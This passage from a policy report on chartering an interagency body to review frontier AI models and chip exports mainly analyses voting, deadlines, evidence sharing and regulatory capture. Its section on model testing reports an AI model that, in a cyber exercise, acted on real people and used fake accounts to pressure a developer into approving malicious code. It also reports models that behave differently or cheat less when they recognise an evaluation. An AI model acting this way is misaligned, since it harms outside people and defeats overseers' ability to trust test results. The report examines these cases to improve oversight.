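If a restriction expires automatically, a harmful model could become available because busy officials missed a deadline. Members might also renew restrictions routinely. The charter could require that the case go to deputy secretaries a few days before the restriction lapses, and allow only one renewal, by vote and with written reasons.

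No single default suits every AI case. The table gives one possible set of defaults, based mainly on whether the government could correct a mistake later.

| Case | If time runs out | Protection against stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update to a hosted model | Approved | The clock stops while the developer owes test results |
| Hosted model with much stronger cyber abilities | Selected defenders only for 14 days, then general release | One renewal, by vote |
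| Publication of a powerful model's weights | Not approved | Deputy secretaries must sign a decision within ten days |
| Shipment of advanced chips to a buyer with suspected military links | Denied | The exporter receives reasons and can refile with new facts |
| Emergency limit on a model already in public use | The limit lapses after 14 days | The case goes to deputy secretaries on day 11 |

The ten-day limit for published weights is the hardest of these to enforce. If the deputies also fail to sign, the weights stay private, so an official who wants that has no reason to hurry. The body could at least publish the number of cases that passed the second deadline and name the departments that had not signed.

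## Getting the evidence to every member

An agency with five days to appeal needs the case file on the first day. Members of an interagency body often work from incomplete files. The applicant may know things it has not told anyone in government. The lead agency may hold documents it has not shared with the other members. Some members' staff may lack the security clearance to read what their colleagues rely on.

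Each gap gives power to whoever holds the information. An applicant that knows more than the government can choose the facts on which the body bases its decision, unless the law requires disclosure or officials can test the applicant's claims. A lead agency that knows more than its partners has more influence than the voting rule gives it, unless all the agencies share a common file. Where only some officials have clearance, the others must trust their conclusions without seeing the evidence. To close that gap, every member agency needs cleared staff with access to the systems that hold the documents.

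### Four systems for one licence application

The information gap between a lead agency and its partners is well documented in export licensing. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) examined how BIS shares information with Defense, Energy and State. Between February 2024 and June 2025, the auditors interviewed officials in all four departments, read BIS's and Defense's written procedures, and compared what they found with federal standards for internal control. They did not test a sample of licences, so the review cannot show how many decisions fuller information would have changed.

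They found the relevant material spread over four systems.

| System | What it holds | Can the other departments use it? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS's internal licensing system, unclassified | The application as BIS processes it | Only at times, such as during long outages of USXPORTS |
| USXPORTS, Defense's classified system | Applications that BIS refers, and the departments' recommendations | Yes |
| BIS's classified SharePoint site | Reports on foreign buyers and other documents since 2016 | On request, if BIS approves |
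| Classified email | Material for meetings on disputed cases | Yes |

The SharePoint site matters most because it holds BIS's reports on how likely a foreign buyer is to misuse or divert a product. Few staff at Defense and Energy have access to it. BIS does not copy the reports into USXPORTS, so Energy's reviewers don't always know there is a report to look for.

Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to start a dispute, because BIS circulates more information once agencies disagree. Some of the escalated cases that ended in agreement may therefore have begun as attempts to get documents.

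Defense officials also identified seven licences from which they said BIS had removed conditions agreed by the Operating Committee. The buyers were in China, India, Singapore, Ukraine and elsewhere. BIS replied that it had eventually imposed conditions on two of the licences, that the conditions on three others repeated promises the exporter had already made, and that those on the last two concerned items or uses outside the application. BIS may have been right that the conditions were redundant, but Defense discovered the removals only while searching old licences for precedents, too late to check or contest that judgement. BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to escalate such disagreements, but this would not have helped here because all seven cases had already been through the committee.

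GAO recommended that Commerce write a long-term workforce plan, give reviewing agencies access to all relevant information, consult them before changing their conditions, and agree with them on written guidance about conditions. Commerce accepted all four recommendations but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists all four as open.

Part of the problem is limited staffing relative to workload. BIS's licensing side had 217 positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while the applications it processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. BIS also said that adding functions to USXPORTS was Defense's job. Neither department had to fix the link between the two systems to keep issuing licences. The 2018 statute already calls for "seamless access to and sharing of export control information", so another statement of principle would add little. A charter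 could instead start each department's 30 days only when that department has the complete file, so that the lead agency would lose time by holding documents back.

### Cases the other members never see

An agency cannot use a shared file if it does not know the case exists. Exporters can ask BIS to classify a product, and the answer often determines whether they need a licence. BIS processed 3,700 of these requests in 2023. In its review of BIS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee objected that BIS alone makes the decision. The regulations require it to ask certain officials in other departments for their views, but people familiar with the process told the committee's staff that BIS routinely ignored them, and there is no procedure for settling disagreements. If BIS decides that a product needs no licence, Defense's specialists may never get to comment on the buyer.

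The claim that BIS ignores advice relies on unnamed officials and comes from a review that was hostile to BIS throughout. The lack of a dispute procedure is easier to verify, and it would matter even if BIS considered advice carefully. The committee recommended requiring BIS to refer items to the departments whose interests those items affect.

The June 2026 order creates the same kind of gate for AI models: the NSA director alone determines which ones the review covers. A model could fall below the cyber threshold and still give expert help with pathogens, and the departments that know about pathogens would not get to examine it. A charter could require the gatekeeper to send members a short list of every model it has excluded, and give any member a week to request a review of one.

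### One threat assessment for all of CFIUS

CFIUS members start from a common document, the Director of National Intelligence's threat analysis, which by statute must incorporate the views of all the intelligence agencies concerned. Treasury and Defense may still disagree about what a buyer's ties to a foreign army imply, but neither has to rely on its own web searches to learn about them. Export licensing has no equivalent step that covers every application. BIS, which has a stake in the outcome, writes the reports on foreign buyers itself.

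Members who rely on a common assessment also share its mistakes, and the earlier voting calculation showed how much accuracy a committee loses when its members' errors coincide. CFIUS limits the damage because its shared analysis includes a statement of its gaps and covers only the threat. Members judge vulnerability and consequence for themselves.

### Why an interested party's report loses detail

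The information gap between applicant and government is harder to close, because the applicant has reasons to slant what it reports. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a decision-maker can learn from such a source. In their model, a better-informed party sends a message to the decision-maker, who cannot check it and then takes an action that affects both.

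Suppose a model's risk is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the developer knows the figure. The body wants restrictions equal to the risk, while the developer always wants them 10 points lighter. If the body believed every report, a developer with a risk of 60 would report 50. Once the body learned to add 10 to each report, the developer would start subtracting 20, and exact figures would soon be uninformative.

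A cruder report can survive. Let the developer say only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at t. The body cannot tell where in either range the risk lies, so it responds with the midpoint, which is t/2 for "low" and (t + 100)/2 for "high". The developer has no reason to misreport if, exactly on the line, it would be equally happy with either response. That happens when the restrictions it wants there, t − 10, lie halfway between the two midpoints. Writing b for the gap between what the two sides want, the calculation gives

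t = 50 + 2b

With a gap of 10 points, the line falls at 70, and the body sets restrictions at either 35 or 85. A gap of 5 leaves room for a third grade between low and high. With a gap of 25, the line reaches 100, so the developer says "low" whatever the risk, and the body learns nothing. Sobel and Crawford proved that, under certain assumptions, a report can convey more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

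The same reasoning applies between agencies. If Commerce tells Defense that a Chinese buyer could easily get a substitute chip, Defense will discount the claim more the more it thinks Commerce wants the sale. Commerce then has trouble convincing Defense even when the claim is true.

Much depends on the assumption that nobody can check the message. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with one it traces to Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot lie. In that case, a developer with excellent test results will show them, so the body will assume that a silent developer has worse ones. This gives the developer with the next-best results a reason to show them too, and so on until only developers with the worst results stay silent. The argument fails if the body does not know which tests a developer has run, because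 silence could mean that there was no test. Requiring developers to register each safety test before running it would fix this with little extra work.

Export officials can check a buyer in person, but they rarely do. In 2023, BIS processed 37,943 licence applications and carried out 1,509 checks on foreign buyers, before or after shipment. That is about one check for every 25 applications.

### Two advocates or one investigator

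A body that wants its own evidence has to decide who should look for it. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) compares a single investigator who searches on both sides of a question with two advocates who each search on one side. The advocates can do better because of their incentives.

Suppose an investigator can search for evidence that a model is dangerous, evidence that it is safe, or both, and each search has a 50% chance of finding something. Evidence on one side alone persuades the body to restrict the model or release it. If both searches succeed, the findings cancel out, and the case is left as it would be if both had failed. If the investigator gets credit only when a report changes the outcome, one search gives a 50% chance of credit. Two searches also give 50%, because exactly one of them has to succeed. The investigator therefore has no reason to make the second search,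 which takes effort without raising the chance of credit.

An advocate for restriction gets credit only if the body restricts the model, which has no chance of happening unless the advocate searches for evidence. A search raises the chance to 25% even if the rival searches too, because the advocate must then find something and the rival must find nothing. The rival faces the same odds, so both searches are worth making, and the body sees evidence from each side.

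The result depends on rewarding people for outcomes. A laboratory that earns its reputation by careful testing may look for evidence on both sides anyway. Rivals can also hide evidence that hurts their case. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that adding a rival can leave the decision-maker worse off when disclosing evidence is costly, since each side may disclose less if it expects the other to disclose. That danger disappears when concealing evidence costs money instead. A body that relies on rival agencies should therefore make filing evidence easy and punish hiding it.

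Interagency bodies already have advocates for different interests, but those advocates often have unequal technical resources. The Defense Department has the NSA to look for dangers in a model, while a rural hospital that needs the model to find flaws in its own software has no laboratory to produce evidence for its side. The charter could assign CISA to argue the hospital's case, give CISA a testing budget, and then have a neutral technical office check both sides' evidence.

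### Who tests frontier models

Developers run most of the tests on frontier models and see the results first. Government testers provide the main check. CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, which show what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. CAISI also convenes a task force of experts from other agencies, who can take part in the tests.

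The task force is a good start on a shared assessment, but CAISI has conflicting roles. It examines the industry while also serving as its main point of contact in government, and it answers to the Commerce Secretary. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that Defense would discount a reassuring CAISI report on a model that Commerce was eager to see released, however good the science was.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of a British government department that has no vote in US decisions. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and its job is to inform governments rather than approve releases. It also publishes its failures, such as a July 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and without the model's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the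 model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before release, although a company may have used earlier versions internally for months. Apollo's business is testing models, so it would gain from deeper access, but a 30-day government review just before release has the same weakness. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff would work inside OpenAI and review its alignment tests. OpenAI signed agreements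 with four assessors that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but wrote that they had less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged in September.

#### Classified scores

An official without clearance may learn from the NSA's benchmarks that a model crossed the threshold, but not by how much or on which tasks. If the model crossed it by attacking one kind of industrial controller, a cleared CISA analyst can ask how many water utilities use that controller. An uncleared colleague can only accept or distrust the result. If three of four agencies simply accept it, the NSA in effect decides how they vote.

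Clearances alone would not solve this. Many people at Defense have them, yet GAO found that few of the department's reviewers could open BIS's secret-level site. The charter should guarantee each member a minimum number of named staff with clearances, accounts on the system and a secure room to work in. Agencies without such staff could use the existing secure facilities at the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed as assessors.

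### Models that recognise a test

Even a fully shared test result can mislead if the model behaved differently because it recognised the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

In autumn 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), reported an experiment on a task built to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one task, and peralice called it tentative.

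Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's actual purpose raised its score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered it. An earlier study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), also suggested that recognizing a test may matter little by itself, because models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

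The AISI incident shows how hard this is to work out afterwards. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it attacked were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

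That advice is sound for a body deciding whether to investigate, but it would be too strict as a rule for blocking releases, because Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that some failures in tests would not recur in real use. Good behaviour in tests deserves caution too. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic reported signs that awareness of a test had shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company said little about whether the effect made the model look safer or more dangerous.

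Test awareness also widens the information gap between developers and government. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use because they worked at OpenAI, which has the usage records. CAISI and the NSA would have to ask for those records. A charter could make that request routine. It could also require testers to run each important test in several versions, with and without a statement of its purpose. If the results differ sharply, members should see the range instead of one score.

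### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Gap it narrows | Main weakness | Rule that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared case file | Between the lead agency and the others | Members may leave the digging to one another | Each member's clock starts when the file is complete |
| One technical assessment with recorded dissent | Between agencies with testers and those without | One error reaches every member | Testers who disagree write and sign their own view |
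| Duties to disclose | Between applicant and government | Cannot produce tests that nobody ran | Developers register tests in advance |
| Cleared staff in every agency | Between cleared and uncleared officials | Slow and expensive to build up | Named staff with accounts and a secure room |

The shared case file should come first, because agencies can set one up without a new law and the other remedies work badly without it. *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* (Stephenson, 2011) describes a general risk that applies here: rules that make the best use of information can weaken officials' incentive to gather it. If Energy's laboratory results go straight to every member, the other agencies may stop running their own tests. The body could share raw evidence at once but keep each agency's conclusions sealed until all have filed theirs.

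Recorded dissent is more useful than a consensus paper that leaves disagreements out. In October, AISI and Anthropic published separate reports on the Mythos 5 incident on the same day. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. An official reading both reports would know which experiment to ask for next, whereas a single agreed text might have included only the finding that newer models had improved.

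Commerce can already demand answers about a chip sale, since an exporter who refuses gets no licence. But participation under the June order is voluntary for model releases, so Congress would have to create a duty to disclose. Until it does, the technical assessment can list every result the developer declined to share, and members can draw their own conclusions.

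## Guarding against capture by industry, by one agency or by the White House

Agencies can consistently favour an exporter, one department's mission or a friend of the President even when they have all read the same complete file. A charter needs to define capture narrowly enough for an auditor to test, because critics often use the word for a run of decisions they dislike.

### What a claim of capture has to show

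*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as regulation being repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must define the public interest in terms that others could prove wrong, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry and that the industry's own efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

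A decision that benefits an industry is weak evidence of capture by itself, because officials may have made a mistake, or a rule that protects the public may also suit large firms. Carpenter and Moss give the example of a letter that Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterwards attorney general, wrote to a railroad president in 1892. Olney only predicted that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view, but scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture.

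Capture also comes in degrees. It is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new agency, and weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation without wiping them out. A licensing office that stops most dangerous sales but lets a few through for favoured firms needs repair, because abolishing it would let all the dangerous sales through.

Defining the public interest is the hardest part. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using the purposes that Congress has written into law. Export control law restricts goods that would strengthen a rival's military, but since 1969 Congress has also required officials to consider whether the buyer could get the same goods from a foreign supplier. Approving a sale that such a supplier could easily replace may therefore serve the law's purpose, even though it also pleases the exporter.

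Carpenter and Moss focus on industries but accept that other interests can capture a regulator. Four kinds of interest could benefit from capturing an interagency body.

| Who benefits | How it could happen on an AI body | Evidence that would support the charge |
|---|---|---|
| An industry | Chipmakers supply all the market data, and licensing officers stop checking it | Approvals rise after lobbying, although nothing about the buyers has changed |
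| One firm, at a rival's expense | A developer's warnings get a competitor's model suspended | The body acts on the firm's complaints but ignores similar complaints about the firm |
| One member's mission | Commerce's duty to promote exports settles the close cases | Other members' conditions disappear at the stages that Commerce runs |
| A political patron | White House aides help a company that has pleased the President | Results depart from published policy and follow the company's standing with the President |

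A company that warns officials about an AI developer may also compete with it. Amazon, whose warning preceded the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic, builds its own AI models. It is also a large investor in Anthropic, and nothing public suggests that it wanted to hurt a competitor. But if officials act on a company's report before checking it, any developer can use such reports to hurt a rival.

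### Did BIS serve exporters?

Some of the people who say BIS favoured exporters used to work with it or run it. Nikakhtar, who performed the duties of BIS's under secretary in 2019, told Congress that corporate lobbying had led the government into "a pattern of ceding vital national security interests" (*Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*, 2023). Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that BIS struggled to reconcile its security mission with Commerce's aim of promoting exports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee quoted Pottinger in its review of BIS, and reported that in the six months to April 2021 BIS approved licences worth $60 billion for sales to Huawei and $40 billion for sales to SMIC, although both companies were on the Entity List.

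Critics also cite approval rates. Nikakhtar put the rate for China at well over 90%, but the figure depends on how one counts applications that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns without a decision. *BIS Best Data Practices*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, gives the rate both ways. Shepardson reported the under secretary's figure for fiscal 2022 for Reuters. BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) covers Chinese companies on the Entity List.

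| Applications counted | Share approved |
|---|---|
| China, fiscal 2018–2022, leaving out returned applications (CSET) | 93% |
| China, fiscal 2018–2022, including returned applications (CSET) | 73% |
| China, fiscal 2022, including returned applications (Shepardson) | 69.9% |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List, 2018–2023, by number (BIS) | 67% |
| Chinese companies on the Entity List, 2018–2023, by value (BIS) | 38% |
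| Arms exports licensed by the State Department, fiscal 2021 (CSET) | 81% |

A returned application is hard to classify because the exporter may have left out information or may not have needed a licence. Nikakhtar said that officers also returned applications to avoid disputes with other departments, and that some exporters then went ahead with the sale. Counting every return as a refusal therefore makes BIS look stricter than it was.

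A more basic objection is that exporters choose which applications to file. Wolf testified at the same hearing that companies rarely pay to prepare applications they expect to be denied (Wolf 2023, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*). Wolf had run export licensing under President Obama and, like Nikakhtar, was advising companies at a law firm by then.

Suppose exporters are considering 1,000 sales and BIS would refuse 400 of them. If the exporters foresee 380 of these refusals and do not apply for those sales, BIS receives 620 applications and approves 600, or 97%. Now suppose BIS loosens its policy and would refuse only 100 of the 1,000 sales. If exporters again fail to foresee 20 refusals, BIS approves 900 of 920 applications, or 98%. It now allows 50% more sales, but the approval rate has barely changed. A high approval rate is therefore poor evidence of capture, and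 a stable rate does not show that BIS has avoided it.

#### What the inspector general tested

The best evidence in BIS's favour is an audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024). It examined 76 of the 17,801 licences for China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022, and found none that broke the rules. If the 76 had been a simple random sample, that result would put the true share of improper approvals below about 3%, or about 530 licences, at 90% confidence. The auditors oversampled some groups, including Hong Kong, so this estimate is only a rough guide.

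The audit tested whether officers had followed procedure. For each licence, the auditors checked that the form was complete, that the product's classification matched its description, that the buyer was allowed to receive it, and that BIS had consulted the other departments. They compared the stated use with the product's normal use in industry, which would not reveal a buyer who had lied. They did not assess whether the licensing policy was wise. An industry that had captured BIS would want loose rules, and officers could follow those rules perfectly, so an audit of procedure could miss the capture.

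The same audit described a policy that industry did like. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China but let Chinese nationals working in the United States use it without a licence. Companies did not want to lose skilled staff, and public comments mostly supported the exemption. BIS relied on the companies to prevent leaks and had no programme to check whether their precautions worked. Wolf argued that if outside pressure swayed one department, the others would stop the licence. But Defense, State and Energy had all cleared this exemption, and the National Security Council had taken part in the discussions. The departments agreed with BIS either because the policy was reasonable or because the same arguments had persuaded everyone.

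The evidence does not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving industry capture. Companies lobbied, but policy mostly moved towards tighter control. Between 2018 and 2023 the number of Chinese parties on the Entity List rose from 218 to 787, and BIS added country-wide chip controls in 2022. Lobbying may have slowed or narrowed these measures, but nobody has shown by how much.

There is better evidence that Commerce's own mission has influenced licensing. A review by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) included a section on licences issued without meeting Defense's conditions. About 25 years later, Defense officials made much the same complaint to GAO about seven licences. Commerce runs the stage at which those conditions went missing. This is consistent with weak capture by one member, although BIS had an explanation for each of the seven.

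### Sixteen licences, a 25% cut and the Gulf agreements

The second Trump administration presents its licensing as proof that exporters no longer get their way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 says that the bureau granted only 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025, and that the Biden administration granted over 2,100, most of them for SMIC and Huawei.

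Part of the gap comes from comparing nine months with four years, but the monthly rate still fell steeply, from an average of about 44 licences over the four years to fewer than two in 2025. It is harder to say what the earlier 2,100 licences showed about President Biden's officials, because many followed policies for Huawei and SMIC that the first Trump administration set in 2019 and 2020, according to BIS's 2024 paper. Some covered office furniture, exercise equipment and touchpad sensors. The 2025 report also omits how many companies applied, so the 16 licences could reflect strict officials, discouraged exporters or that summer's backlog.

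The fall does show how much political leaders can change without altering the voting rules. The departments, the committees and the statute were the same in 2025 as in 2024. Such a change is not in itself capture, since voters may elect a President who wants fewer sales to Huawei.

The deal on chip sales to China raises more serious questions. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold there. The 2018 export-control statute forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application, and Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) quoted former officials who doubted the deal was legal. A BIS official also said the licences did not list the payment as a condition, so another department could have read every licence without learning of it.

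When President Trump allowed sales of the H200 that December, he raised the share to 25%, and in January the government turned it into an import tariff. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips must enter the United States for laboratory tests before they go to China, and the tariff falls due when they arrive. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggested that the tariff might avoid the ban on licence fees. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, described it as a way round the Constitution's ban on export taxes as well. The laboratory test has a security purpose, but it also brings the chips into the country, where the government can tax them, and an outsider can't tell from the rule which purpose mattered more.

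This episode comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard than the approval rates do. The statute bars selling licences, which gives a clear measure of the public purpose, and policy shifted sharply in the exporter's favour, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The cause of the shift is less certain. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) said Trump and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had brokered the arrangement. But AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) called it a licensing agreement between Washington and Beijing, which would make trade diplomacy a rival explanation. The January rule also covered AMD's comparable chips, which is evidence against the President favouring a single firm.

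Whatever the motive, the tariff means the government loses revenue when it refuses a sale. The sums are small for a national budget. The forum post cited an estimate of $6.5 billion in revenue, and Nvidia had sold only $2.4 billion of the chips in the quarter before it stopped shipping them. A 25% tariff on those sales would yield about $600 million. The revenue could still matter to an official whose superiors have announced it as an achievement. An AI body's charter should forbid any payment, in whatever legal form, that depends on an approval.

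BIS also reports that it helped negotiate agreements that let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia buy advanced American chips. It describes the security conditions as strong but does not set them out, and it does not say whether Defense, State or Energy objected. The agreements may be sound, but BIS must later judge individual licences under deals it helped to make, and an official who refused a Gulf buyer would be casting doubt on the bureau's own work. A charter could require every member to approve such an agreement in writing before anyone signs it, and bar the people who negotiated it from deciding the licences that follow.

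### Which safeguards have had an effect

Inspectors general have the clearest record of changing what BIS does. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 checks on goods already shipped to China and Hong Kong. Of these, 99 were still open, including 23 that officers had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had failed to put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on its watch list, which triggers closer screening of future licences. BIS's managers learned of these omissions only from the audit, and then added the parties to the list, opened investigations or did both.

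But audits come late, and this one, published in June 2026, covered checks from fiscal 2020 to 2024. At BIS's request, the public version does not identify the goods that went unchecked. Inspectors general also offer weak protection against the White House, because the President can dismiss them, as Trump did with more than a dozen in January 2025.

Disclosure to Congress can work faster. Nikakhtar complained that BIS's annual reports lumped licences together so broadly that nobody could judge the policy. BIS published its figures on listed Chinese companies only after the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for the data. A law that Trump signed in August 2025 requires such reporting every year, but only on buyers that are on the Entity List or the list of military end-users. The law is too new for anyone to measure its effect. Timing also matters, because the public did not see the H200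 records until months after BIS approved the sales.

Courts have done little to check export decisions. The 2018 statute exempts them from the ordinary law under which judges strike down arbitrary government action. The House committee's staff knew of no Chinese company that had ever won a case over its place on the Entity List. But Anthropic's August victory over the Defense Department shows that courts can restrain political retaliation when the law lets them hear the case. Judicial review mainly protects companies that the government has refused or restricted, so it guards much better against a White House that is hostile to a company than against one that favours it. A chipmaker that gets its licence has no reason to sue, and a member of the public who fears the sale would struggle to show a court that it harms them personally.

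Written reasons make the other safeguards possible. The inspector general could test 76 licences only because officers had recorded each step. The export rules, however, do not require an agency to give reasons when it recommends approval, and they let BIS return an application instead of deciding it. A charter should require reasons whether an application is approved, denied or returned. It should also require members to record any contact with an applicant or the White House about a pending case.

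A career chair doesn't need to raise campaign money and can stay on when the administration changes. The Operating Committee's chair showed independence from the other departments by deciding 60 cases in three years against the majority of them. That record doesn't show independence from Commerce, whose secretary appoints the chair. A fixed term would help, as would a rule requiring the secretary to tell Congress why a chair left early.

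It is harder to show that recusal and post-employment rules work. Federal law already bars officials from deciding matters in which they have a financial interest, and restricts lobbying by former officials on cases they handled. The conflict-of-interest ban does not apply to the President, which is a large gap if the concern is political patronage. An official's later job is also a poor guide to their views. Wolf and Nikakhtar both went from Commerce to law firms that advise companies, and they gave Congress nearly opposite accounts of BIS.

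| Safeguard | Beneficiary it guards against best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general with access to every file | An industry or one member | Takes staff away from current cases; findings arrive late |
| Licence reports to Congress | An industry or a political patron | May expose customers, prices and product plans |
| Court review | A rival firm or a hostile White House | Delay, and judges must weigh classified evidence |
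| Written reasons and contact logs | All four | Adds work to each case; published reasons may reveal trade secrets |
| Career chair with a fixed term | A political patron | Elected leaders find it harder to change a failing policy |
| Recusal and post-employment rules | An industry or a rival firm | Shrinks a small pool of experts, many of whom come from AI companies |

Delay can be expensive for exporters. In a survey by the US-China Business Council (2026), which represents American companies trading with China, 82% of the companies asked about pending licences said that most of those licences covered products with comparable foreign alternatives. The council has an interest in faster approvals, but delay is a legitimate concern for goods that foreign competitors also sell. An interagency body can limit the cost by reserving its heaviest procedures for disputed cases, which are a small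 share of export applications.

To protect trade secrets, the body can give congressional committees and the inspector general full details, such as a company's order book or a model's unreleased abilities, while publishing only the buyer's country, the type of product and the outcome. Most commercial details lose their value after a year or two, and the body could then publish more.

### Warning signs from outside

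People without access to the files can still notice patterns. Each sign in the table has an innocent explanation, which an investigator should try to rule out before alleging capture.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The President or a minister announces a result before the members have reviewed the case | The announcement set a general policy and left individual cases open |
| One company gets answers much faster than its competitors for similar products | It files better applications |
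| The body restricts a model soon after a rival complains, without publishing a test of its own | The danger was urgent and the evidence classified |
| Returned applications rise while recorded disputes fall | New exporters are making more mistakes |
| Additions to a restricted list stop during trade talks | Staff are working on other countries |
| The government begins to earn money from approvals | The charge covers the cost of testing |
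| Testers stop publishing their evaluations | The results would help attackers |
| Early access to new models goes mainly to companies close to the White House | Those companies run the most important networks |

Some of these explanations are easy to check. A charge that covers the cost of testing should stay roughly the same whether a shipment is worth $1 million or $1 billion, whereas a 25% tariff rises with the shipment's value. If a pause in new listings is due to a staff shortage, it should affect every country and should not end on the same day as the trade talks.

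## Two AI cases run through three possible charters

A charter's rules on voting, deadlines and evidence affect one another, so running one case through all of them can expose problems that a drafter would otherwise miss. Both cases here, and the companies in them, are fictional. In the first, a competitor tells the Commerce Secretary that users can bypass the safeguards on a model already in public use. In the second, a foreign cloud company applies to buy 50,000 advanced chips.

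A four-member body votes on each case. Commerce, Defense and Energy are always members, and the fourth is Homeland Security for models and State for chips. All three charters assume that Congress has given the body power to bind developers and exporters, and that members may not use their own powers while a case is open.

The consensus charter follows CFIUS. Every member must agree before the body restricts a model or licenses a sale, and the President settles any deadlock. The chair charter follows export licensing. A civil servant appointed by Commerce decides after hearing the members, who can appeal to assistant secretaries, then department heads, then the President. A restriction takes effect at once, but a licence takes effect only after any appeals are resolved. If an appeal ends in a tie, the chair's decision stands.

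Under the majority charter, a licence, a first release or a lasting restriction needs three of the four votes, so a tie defeats any of them. Two members can restrict a released model for 14 days without a full vote, and three votes can renew that restriction once.

### Emergency orders that expire

The closest American model for such a restriction is BIS's temporary denial order, which cuts off a company's export privileges without a hearing. Under eCFR's *Temporary denials*, the order must describe an "imminent violation" of export law and can last up to 180 days. BIS must request a renewal at least 20 days before the order expires, and the company can then demand a hearing. The company can also appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to make a recommendation. The under secretary who runs BIS then has five working days to decide, and the order stays in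 force during the appeal.

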